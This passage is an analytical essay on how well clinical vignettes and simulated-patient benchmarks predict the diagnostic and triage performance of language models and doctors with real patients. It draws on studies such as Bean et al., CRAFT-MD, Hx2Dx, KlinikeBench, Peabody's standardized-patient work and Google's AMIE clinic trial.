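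The algorithm also favored cases with more answers, to give readers more information. The vignettes are therefore fuller than the histories they represent, averaging 19.4 answered questions compared with about 15 for a typical assessment in the same group. In an early review, medical experts found contradictions in some vignettes, such as symptoms with incompatible timelines. The team plans to correct these and have five experts agree on the urgency of each case before releasing the set. It has not yet used the vignettes to compare tools.

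The answers date from the patient's first contact with the service, so hindsight had little chance to shape them and the records contain no final diagnosis. The vignettes can test whether a tool sends people to the right place, but testing whether it names the right disease would require finding out what happened to the patients afterward.

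## What is lost when the history is handed over ready-made?

Someone has already done most of the work of a first visit before a model is given the vignette about the woman with the sore temple.

| Work in a first visit | What might happen in the clinic | What a reader of the vignette gets |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the complaint | She says she's "just not right" and talks about her hairdresser | A headache over the right temple for three weeks |
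| Choosing questions | The doctor has to think of asking about chewing | The jaw pain, without asking |
| Turning lay words into medical terms | "My eye went funny" could mean blurred, double or lost vision | Sight in one eye that dimmed for a few minutes |
| Noticing what goes unsaid | She never mentions her weight, and the doctor wonders whether she has lost any | No sign that anything is missing |
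| Examining the patient | The doctor feels the artery at her temple | Nothing here, or a written finding in a fuller case |
| Deciding when to stop | The doctor can ask another question or send her to hospital now | The text ends |

A vignette score can't show how well a model would gather the history itself. To test this, researchers have had members of the public describe a case to a model in their own words, or had a second model play the patient.

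### When people describe the symptoms themselves

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), asked 1,298 British adults to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios included one about a student whose severe headache begins suddenly at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. A condition on any of their lists counted as relevant.

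The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
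| Model mentioned one while chatting with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

When the models were given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The people they were helping named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. About 26 points of that drop had occurred by the time the models replied, probably because people had not passed on everything in the scenario. A larger drop followed when people left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People included an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

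The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the groups with a model, but it too must have named one in fewer than half of its answers. The groups with a model chose the right disposition less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. One match was enough for a correct answer, so a longer list was more likely to be correct, and a model given a scenario may well list more conditions than the one or two that most people wrote down. Disposition is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. The models alone averaged 56.3% on disposition, at least 12 points more than the people using them.

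The team read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second person said the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of such a bleed. That omission may explain the different advice, but the first reply was still wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck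 is an emergency even without a sudden onset.

These conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Newer models might ask for the missing facts more often or explain their suggestions better, but this study can't show whether they do. The participants were also acting from a ready-made history that included irrelevant details, and had to decide which parts to pass on. A person with real gallstones could answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, and would have more reason to read the reply carefully than someone paid £2.25, though pain or fear might also make the conversation worse.

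### Advice before questions

On July 28, 2026, Hua and colleagues tested how three newer models, OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, handle the start of a conversation. They used four invented cases that open with a short, vague message. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions thirst, a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Another patient suspects a pulled leg muscle, then mentions a swollen calf, a long ride and hormonal contraception.

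In 9 of the 12 baseline runs, the model's first reply included advice on managing at home before the patient had answered any questions. In the calf case, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a clot. The team then repeated the runs with a short instruction to first ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, and only then give advice. With that instruction, none of the 12 first replies opened with home care.

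Most of the baseline replies had also asked useful questions, but alongside the advice. The order matters more for a sick person who closes the chat after two paragraphs about bland food than for someone who reads to the end, and some early advice, such as taking small sips of water, may be reasonable. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warning signs and questions even without the instruction. The problem appeared when the patient's own explanation sounded harmless.

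Models that asked questions first did not always ask the right ones. In the adaptive runs, where the simulated patient gave facts only when asked, the long ride came up in all six calf conversations. In the vomiting conversations, diabetes came up before the patient's scripted disclosure in one of three without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Every model recognized the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. A vignette that included the skipped insulin would have tested only whether the models recognized the danger.

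The counts from this small demonstration are not estimates of how often models behave this way. The researchers ran three models once on each of four patient cases, for 12 runs in total, and chose the cases to expose the problem. They judged the transcripts themselves, without blinding or outside validation. They tested no doctors. They also included no control cases in which the complaint was harmless, so the study can't show whether the instruction would lead models to question people unnecessarily.

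### Tests in which the model must ask

In larger benchmarks, the model is not shown the case and must collect the facts itself. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, CRAFT-MD, in which the model takes the history. A language model with a vignette in its prompt plays the patient and answers in everyday words. The model under test asks questions until it is ready to give a diagnosis. The evaluation used 2,000 vignettes, mostly from US licensing-exam questions. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the four models in the main comparison.

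| What GPT-4 had to work with | Four answer options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own conversation, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Its own conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's first statement | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Asking questions doubled GPT-4's accuracy when it had no answer options. But it still scored about 20 points lower than when it read the vignette. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph, so that the facts were no longer scattered over many replies, recovered only 4.2 points with options and less than one point without them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from facts that never came up, or that lost precision in the patient's everyday wording.

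Dermatologists also reviewed 45 of GPT-4's conversations about skin diseases. They judged that it had gathered the complete relevant history in 32, but that a single diagnosis was most likely in only 24. So in at least eight conversations, GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history, but no single diagnosis was most likely. For many of the skin cases in the public sets, the dermatologists said they would need to see a picture, so better questioning alone can't make up for the missing examination.

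In VivaBench, the benchmark in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a model asks about the history and requests parts of the physical examination, then commits to a provisional diagnosis before it can order blood tests and scans. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 17% of the time at the provisional stage and 35% at the end, compared with 69% when it was given the full case. The provisional stage is the closest to an early encounter, but the full case includes test results, so the gap between 17% and 69% doesn't come only from what the model failed to ask. A fairer comparison would give the model the complete history and examination findings without the test results.

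An AI classifier attributed 348 of the models' failures on VivaBench to pursuing the wrong hypotheses and 291 to settling on a diagnosis too soon, compared with 90 to inadequate tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 4.4 requests about history and examination per case, though one request could cover several items.

In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss on 468 cases, averaging 12.75 points across 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. The size of the loss evidently depends on the cases and rules as well as the model.

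### Whose questions were better?

A model can fail in conversation because it collects the wrong facts or because it misreads the right ones. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, tried to distinguish these two causes by letting models work from each other's interviews. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, turns 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated visits. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question the patient, request examinations and tests in any order, and stop at any point within 50 turns. If it orders a scan that the real doctors obtained, it sees the actual image.

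GLM 5.3 Flash did best in these visits. The researchers removed its final diagnoses from the transcripts and asked the other models to diagnose the same patients from its interviews. The table counts partly correct diagnoses as successes.

| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (same) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
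| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model scored between 24.8 and 36.5 points lower when it had to conduct the visit than when it was given the full case. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing from the full case but came third in conversation, so someone who used written cases to choose a model for taking histories would have passed over two better ones.

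Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when it was given GLM's interviews, which is good evidence that its own weak questioning had limited it. But the experiment may exaggerate the effect, because GLM's transcripts included its written readings of the images, and a series of questions can reveal what the questioner suspects. If GLM asked about tick bites, fever and a rash, the questions gave Llama a hint about the diagnosis in addition to the patient's answers. GPT-6 Luna regained only about a quarter of its loss, so even the best interviewer in the study had missed a good deal of information.

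Asking more questions was not enough to ensure a correct diagnosis. Visits that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually slightly longer than those that ended in a correct one, perhaps because harder cases take more turns. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their results differed by more than 20 points.

These are smaller or cheaper models, not the best of late 2026. The journal also chooses its cases partly because they are unusual. The visits continue well beyond an early encounter, to biopsies and scans, and a biopsy report in the full case may reveal the diagnosis.

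### Right diagnosis, incomplete visit

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tests stronger models and also grades how they reach the diagnosis. Clinicians wrote its 333 cases, each with a simulated patient and a hidden list of requirements. To pass, a model must name the right disease, ask about every essential topic, use every required tool (to order a blood test, for instance) and get the details of certain actions right. The typical case has four essential topics and five required tools.

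Claude Opus 5 had the best results of the 31 models, making the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but meeting all the requirements in only 29.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. Strong models can therefore often reach the right diagnosis on clinician-written cases even when they have to ask for the facts. These cases are probably easier than the journal's, since the writers started from a chosen disease and its known findings.

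The low pass rates are due in large part to all-or-nothing marking, as were the failure rates for differential diagnosis in Rao and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the essential topics on average, so it would cover all four topics in a typical case about 65% of the time if its omissions were independent. It used all the required tools in 44.1% of cases. Multiplying 65% by 44.1% and by its diagnostic accuracy gives a pass rate of about 26%, close to the actual one. Missed tools therefore lowered its pass rate more than missed questions did. The scoring program checks only whether each required tool's name appears in the log, not whether the result was useful, so some failures may reflect the case writer's preferences more than unsafe care.

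Some models did better in conversation than from a written case. GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points in diagnostic accuracy compared with a version that supplied the patient's details in a single message. That message contained only intake information, such as the complaint, its duration, past illnesses and medicines, while in conversation GPT-5.4 could ask for more and order tests. CRAFT-MD and Hx2Dx, whose results seem to contradict this one, used written versions that already contained everything the model could find out.

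DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score instead fell from 63.9% to 29.4%. Its questions covered 87.8% of the essential topics, so poor questioning is an unlikely explanation. It may have had trouble operating the simulated clinic or recording a diagnosis before its turns ran out. A score from an interactive test can thus depend on skills that have little to do with medicine.

### The patient is a model too

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) points out that a patient simulator is part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what evidence the interviewer can get. In nearly all the tests above, the simulator is a language model working from a script based on a finished case, so any hindsight in the case can pass into its answers.

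A script also can't cover every question an interviewer might ask. CRAFT-MD's simulated patient was almost always accurate about facts in the vignette, but when a question went beyond them, it said that the information was unavailable or denied having the symptom. A false "no" about weight loss could lead a good interviewer away from the right disease. VivaBench avoids some of this unpredictability by looking up answers in a structured record, optionally without a language model. It still reports a standard blood test as normal if the case doesn't mention it, and a lookup table can't reproduce the way people talk.

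Designers must also decide how forthcoming the patient should be. In Hx2Dx, the patient answers only the question asked, since a talkative one would reveal too much of the case. Many real patients volunteer more than that, and others give vague or contradictory answers. *VeriSim* (2026) adds this kind of noise to simulated patients' replies. The noise lowered the accuracy of Meditron-70B, an older medical model, from 78.4% to 62.8%, and that of the smaller BioMistral-7B from 64.2% to 41.8%. A benchmark with clear, cooperative patients may therefore overstate how well a model would do with real ones, while a benchmark with unusually terse patients may understate it.

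Changing the model that plays the patient can also change the scores. Fang and colleagues changed it for 50 of their cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model met all the requirements.

| Model tested | GPT-5.4-mini as patient | GPT-5.4 as patient | Claude Sonnet 5 as patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 38 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 16 | 6 |
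| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 24 | 18 |

The team concludes that the choice of patient changes scores but broadly preserves rankings. Even the changes in score are hard to interpret, because each new patient required new conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 8% in this experiment but 20% in another in the same paper, which apparently used the same 50 cases and the same GPT-5.4-mini patient. Chance could therefore account for much of the variation in the table.

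Hx2Dx uses Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to play the patient, supply the test results and mark the diagnoses, and also tests it as one of the seven models. A model might interpret its own style of answer more easily or mark it more generously. There is no obvious sign of this, since Gemini had the second-largest loss in conversation, but using a different model for each role would remove the doubt.

Researchers usually check simulated patients by asking clinicians whether the patients seem real. Thirty clinicians gave KlinikeBench's conversations an average of 3.76 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.45 for reference conversations adapted from real ones. Since simulated patients can't be more human than real ones, such ratings partly measure how well a conversation fits the raters' expectations. The adaptation may also have made the reference conversations less natural. *GPAgentBench-2K*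 (2026) uses real general-practice records and makes some patients vague or disoriented. Two senior physicians judged whether each reply agreed with the record and whether a real patient could have said it. Every reply can pass that check even if the simulated patients as a group are far more consistent than real patients.

Comparing simulated patients with real ones would be better, but privacy makes recordings hard to get, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses dialogue from human actors instead. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients with depression to human ones and reports that they behave differently, and that how much they differ depends on the model and its setup.

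In the most direct comparison, Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models about the same ten scenarios. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people had. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

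Scenarios that were easy for simulated users were not reliably easy for people. The relationship was weak for disposition. For naming conditions, the team found "no relationship at all", but ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a moderate one. The experiment also tested only one simulator, built on a 2024 model with one prompt. A newer simulator might behave more like the participants, but testing this would require giving people and the simulator the same cases again.

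## Do vignette scores predict performance with real patients?

Vignette scores can mislead in two ways. They can differ from a model's accuracy with real patients, for instance when a model diagnoses 86% of written cases correctly but only 70% of real patients. They can also rank models in the wrong order, so that the model with the best score is not the best with real patients. A hospital needs an accurate score to estimate how many patients a model would misdiagnose, but it needs only the correct ranking to choose between two models.

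Researchers can check either by testing the same doctor or model on vignettes and on patients with matching illnesses. They did this with doctors long before ChatGPT existed.

### The same doctors on paper and in the clinic

In 1997, Peabody and colleagues sent trained actors to the outpatient clinics of 20 physicians at two American veterans' medical centers. The physicians had agreed to take part, but the actors came unannounced. Each physician saw eight cases, covering four common conditions, and answered vignettes that matched the actors' cases exactly. The team checked what the physicians had written in the medical records of those visits. The results appeared in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). For a larger study in 2004, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, the researchers added two private medical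 centers and randomly selected 116 physicians to see the actors.

| Study | Score with actors | Score on vignettes | Score from medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| 2004 | 73% | 68% | 63% |

These percentages measure quality of care, which is broader than diagnostic accuracy. In the first study, the team used national guidelines and local expert panels to list what a physician should do in each case, then counted how much of it the physician did. The list covered the history, physical examination, diagnosis and treatment, so a physician who named every disease correctly could still lose marks for skipping questions.

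In both studies, physicians scored about five points lower on the vignettes than with the actors. The usual worry about language models is the opposite, that written cases overstate their performance. The physicians' scores from medical records were lower still, probably because doctors don't write down everything they do. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) also describes a related study in which records were inaccurate about the doctor's diagnosis 43% of the time.

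A small average gap doesn't show that vignettes rank individual doctors correctly. The invented scores below have the same averages as the 2004 study, but in the last column the doctor who scores highest on the vignettes scores lowest in the clinic.

| | Vignettes | Actors, if the order holds | Actors, if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 60% | 65% | 81% |
| Doctor B | 68% | 73% | 73% |
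| Doctor C | 76% | 81% | 65% |
| Average | 68% | 73% | 73% |

The real studies provide some evidence that vignettes rank groups correctly. In the first, vignette scores differed in the expected directions between the two sites and between levels of training. In the second, according to UCSF, vignette scores were closer than scores from records to the scores with actors at all four sites, for all eight types of case and at every level of training. The first team accordingly recommended vignettes for measuring the care that a group of physicians provides. A hospital choosing a language model would want stronger support, because this evidence concerns group averages and the hospital would be choosing a single model.

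### Knowing what to do and doing it

Vignettes predicted practice much less well in rural India. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues studied 340 health practitioners in the state of Bihar, 80% of whom had no formal medical degree (*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, 2015). In an interview, each practitioner worked through two invented cases, a two-year-old with diarrhea and a child with pneumonia. One interviewer read out scripted answers to the practitioner's questions, so this "vignette" was partly a conversation. Within two months of giving consent, each practitioner also received an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a child who was at home with one of the two illnesses.

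| | Vignette | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhea: offered oral rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Diarrhea: offered potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Diarrhea: stated the correct diagnosis | 73.8% | 3.4% |
| Pneumonia: offered antibiotics, with or without other drugs | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| Pneumonia: stated the correct diagnosis | 57.6% | 8.0% |

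Oral rehydration salts, which replace lost fluid, are cheap and were the right treatment for the child with diarrhea. Most practitioners mentioned them in an interview, but fewer than one in five gave them to the child's father. The difference between what practitioners know and what they do is called the know-do gap.

Correct diagnoses fell even more, mostly because practitioners rarely stated any diagnosis. Only 11 of the 178 practitioners who saw the father of the child with diarrhea stated one, and 6 were right. For pneumonia, 19 of 162 stated one, and 13 were right. The interviewers had prompted nearly everyone to give a diagnosis, whereas in practice the practitioners went straight to treatment. A test that always requires a diagnosis can't measure how often someone would offer one unprompted.

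Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small. On most measures, practitioners did equally badly on the vignette and with the actor playing the child's father, and slightly more of them prescribed correctly for the actor (13.0%) than on the vignette (8.8%). But the rates for antibiotics differ by 19 points, because 21.0% of practitioners gave the father no treatment, compared with 4.7% on the vignette. Some of them may have been right to wait, since they could not examine the child. About a third of those who saw the father asked him to bring the child in.

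In this study, individual practitioners who scored higher on the vignettes also asked the father more of the essential questions about diarrhea, by 3.3 percentage points for each point on the knowledge scale. For pneumonia the estimate was 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from -2.3 to 3.6, so the link could be absent or as strong as it was for diarrhea. Practitioners who worked longer hours asked the actors fewer questions, but working hours had no significant association with the number of questions they asked on the vignettes. Vignettes may therefore not show what busy practitioners do when other patients are waiting.

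A second Indian study, *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, also found that health-care providers did better on vignettes than with actors playing patients. Of 69 providers, 50 (73%) ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test on the vignette, but seven (10%) did so with an actor.

It isn't clear why vignettes understated performance in the American clinics and overstated it so badly in India. The practitioners differed in training and working conditions, and the American figures average over many small steps, while the Indian figures concern a few decisive ones. There is no standard way to convert a vignette score into a clinic score, even for doctors.

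A correction made for people also might not suit a language model. The Bihar practitioners spent an average of 1.6 minutes with the father of the child with diarrhea, but a model isn't rushed by waiting patients. Its know-do gap is more likely to come from not asking about a danger it would recognize if told, as happened in some of the simulated chats about vomiting.

### Models on real emergency records

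Language models did poorly in the first large tests on hospital records. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested open models built on Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four common abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed patients significantly less accurately than doctors did, and their performance depended on the order and amount of information they were given. Those models are now outdated, but the study showed that a model could do well on medical exams and still handle a real record poorly.

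A newer study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), had a very different result. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They cut off each record at three points: after the first assessment on arrival (triage), after the emergency physician had seen the patient, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, two senior physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, listed possible diagnoses. Two other senior physicians marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

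The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | Triage | After the emergency physician | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. It succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients at that point, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician. The differences in the quality of the lists were statistically significant at the first two points but not the third. The sample was small, though, so the model's 67.1% at triage has a wide confidence interval, from about 56% to 77%.

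This is much better evidence about early encounters than a vignette provides. The researchers took the text directly from the health record, with its gaps and untidiness, and at the triage stage the model had only what staff had recorded by then. The blinding also worked. When asked whether a list came from a person or a machine, one of the two physicians marking the lists answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. The marking was less reliable, as the physicians gave the same quality score to only 54% of the lists.

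The 67.1% is not directly comparable with the result of the hindsight audit, in which small models were right only about a quarter of the time from triage information. The audit counted only the first answer, its models were far weaker than o1, and the available records differed.

The physicians in this comparison had not treated the patients. They worked from the same text as the model and could not see who was pale or struggling to breathe. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to a press release that described o1 as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". He says the task was to write a second opinion, with no real-time decisions and no patients to manage. Brodeur and colleagues themselves similarly note that emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent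 a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that the diagnosis often comes later.

The article's claims also became more modest before publication. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported 79 emergency cases and "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The *Science* version has 76 cases and does not use the word "superhuman". The accuracy figures changed by three points or less, and o1 was ahead at all three stages in both versions.

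### Did the vignettes predict the emergency results?

The same article includes five experiments with written cases. Most of them tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, and compared it with GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o. The figures below therefore don't compare a single model's performance on both the written cases and the emergency cases.

On 70 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. That 88.6% is 21 points higher than o1's score at triage and 7 points higher than its score at admission. Neither difference measures how much vignettes overstate performance with real patients, because the published cases are unusually hard, which should lower the score, and they contain far more information than a triage record, which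 should raise it.

As far as these results go, the models rank in the same order on both kinds of test. The newer model beat the older one on the journal's cases, and o1 beat GPT-4o on the emergency records.

The vignette and emergency results agree less well on how models compare with doctors. One set of vignettes unfolds in stages and begins with a triage presentation, so its first stage is the closest match to the emergency study. For 18 of those cases, researchers counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior physicians or junior ones. That result gave no reason to expect that the largest lead in the emergency study would come at triage. However, the two studies used different measures, and a list can include every dangerous possibility and still leave out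 the disease the patient has.

On six vignettes that had never been public, o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary reference material. After adjusting for differences between cases and between physicians, the model's estimated advantage was 20.2 points, with a confidence interval (-0.4 to 40.9) that includes zero. Six cases are too few to predict much about performance in an emergency department.

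### Ninety-eight patients at a clinic

Staff had already questioned the patients in the emergency study, but Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had to do the questioning itself in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). The AMIE study appeared as a preprint in March and in *The Lancet* in October. Its patients came from a primary care practice at the same Boston hospital as the emergency study, and Peter Brodeur is the first author of both.

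Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent but non-emergency complaint completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarized their answers, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat live. The doctor or nurse practitioner seeing the patient received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

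AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and came first for 55 (56%, with a confidence interval from about 46% to 66%). The system ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. These scores are therefore averages for two models, both now well behind the best.

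Three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis eight weeks after the visit by reading the patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes. They did not see AMIE's output. Waiting eight weeks is an advantage over using the diagnosis from the first appointment, because some illnesses become recognizable only with time.

But the diagnoses used to score AMIE were not independent of it. The clinicians had its list of suggestions before they saw the patients, and what they wrote afterward became part of the record. In surveys covering 44 visits where the clinician had been able to read the material, 57% said that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the clinician recorded that diagnosis for lack of a better idea, AMIE would be scored as correct.

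A diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 patients. For the other 52, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment, often because the problem went away by itself. AMIE tended to be more accurate in the second group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its suggestions may have influenced some of the clinicians' diagnoses, or those illnesses may have been easier to recognize. To rule out such influence, researchers could let AMIE interview patients but withhold its suggestions until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis.

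### How AMIE compared with the clinicians

Eight physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

That does not show that AMIE diagnoses as well as a doctor. The clinicians had the advantage of the patient's full record, a physical examination if they wanted one, and AMIE's transcript. To hide which list was AMIE's, the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, which disadvantaged AMIE more because it usually listed more conditions. A study of 98 patients could also miss a moderate difference in either direction.

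In earlier studies with actors playing patients, AMIE did better than primary care physicians at diagnosis. Its lead disappeared in the clinic, which could mean that the actors had made it look better than it was. It could equally mean that the earlier studies had put the doctors at a disadvantage by making them communicate by text, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues acknowledge. The underlying model had also changed. The patients' ratings are easier to interpret. They tended to be lower than the actors' ratings, especially for trust, probably because the actors had no private medical history of their own at stake. Fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest.

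Real patients also sometimes want to discuss something other than the complaint in their appointment record, whereas the complaint stated in a vignette is reliably the one being tested. Two people had to leave the study partway through for this reason. One had a concern involving pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, both of which the study excluded.

### What zero safety stops means

The supervising physicians were to stop a chat if the patient asked to end it, or if they saw an immediate risk of someone being harmed, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm. They stopped none of the 100 chats. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a serious problem in a system used by thousands of people.

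The preprint describes three occasions when supervisors spoke up. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reporting on the *Lancet* version, says that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Two of the three comments in the preprint concerned emergencies, the area where the study provides the least evidence, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care and AMIE sent no participants to emergency care.

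The participants were also a selected group. The 100 completed chats represent about 7% of the 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study. Participants needed a computer, because the supervision system did not work with phones, and had to have English as their main language. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Patients with the longest medical histories and medication lists, who might have been the hardest cases for AMIE, were probably underrepresented.

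All the patients chatted with AMIE, so the study has no comparison group. Google's announcement by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, emphasizes a benefit this design can't establish. Clinicians said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared, but patients who had filled in a good questionnaire or spent half an hour thinking about their symptoms might have been better prepared too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and Schaekermann is one of its authors.

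The clinic study of AMIE showed that most patients who started a chat could complete it, and that a system with no access to their records could gather enough information to list the right diagnosis most of the time. No vignette could have shown this. The study provides no evidence on whether vignettes rank models correctly, because it tested only one system.

### How to test whether the order holds

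The best evidence that written cases can rank models wrongly still comes from simulations. In one set of simulated visits, the model that did best on full cases came third when it had to ask the questions. The newer model came first on both the journal's cases and the emergency records, but the emergency study compared only two models, and two rankings of two models would agree half the time by chance.

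A proper test would need more models. If five models took both a vignette test and a test with real patients, the two rankings would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times. They would match exactly or differ only by a swap of two adjacent models about 4% of the time by chance.

It would also need many patients. Suppose one model is truly five points better than another, and for 20% of patients one model is right and the other wrong. A study of 76 patients would rank them in the wrong order roughly one time in eight, and would occasionally show a tie. With five closely matched models, some would rank differently on patients than on vignettes even if the vignettes were perfect. The researchers could estimate how much the rankings would differ by chance by splitting the patients randomly into two halves and ranking the models on each. If the vignette ranking differed from the patient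 ranking no more than the two halves differed from each other, there would be no sign that the vignettes were at fault.

Each vignette should describe one of the patients in the study, just as Peabody's vignettes matched the cases the actors presented. Otherwise, a difference in case mix alone could change the ranking. The vignette writer should use only what was known at the first visit, and the treating clinicians should record their own answers before seeing the models' answers.
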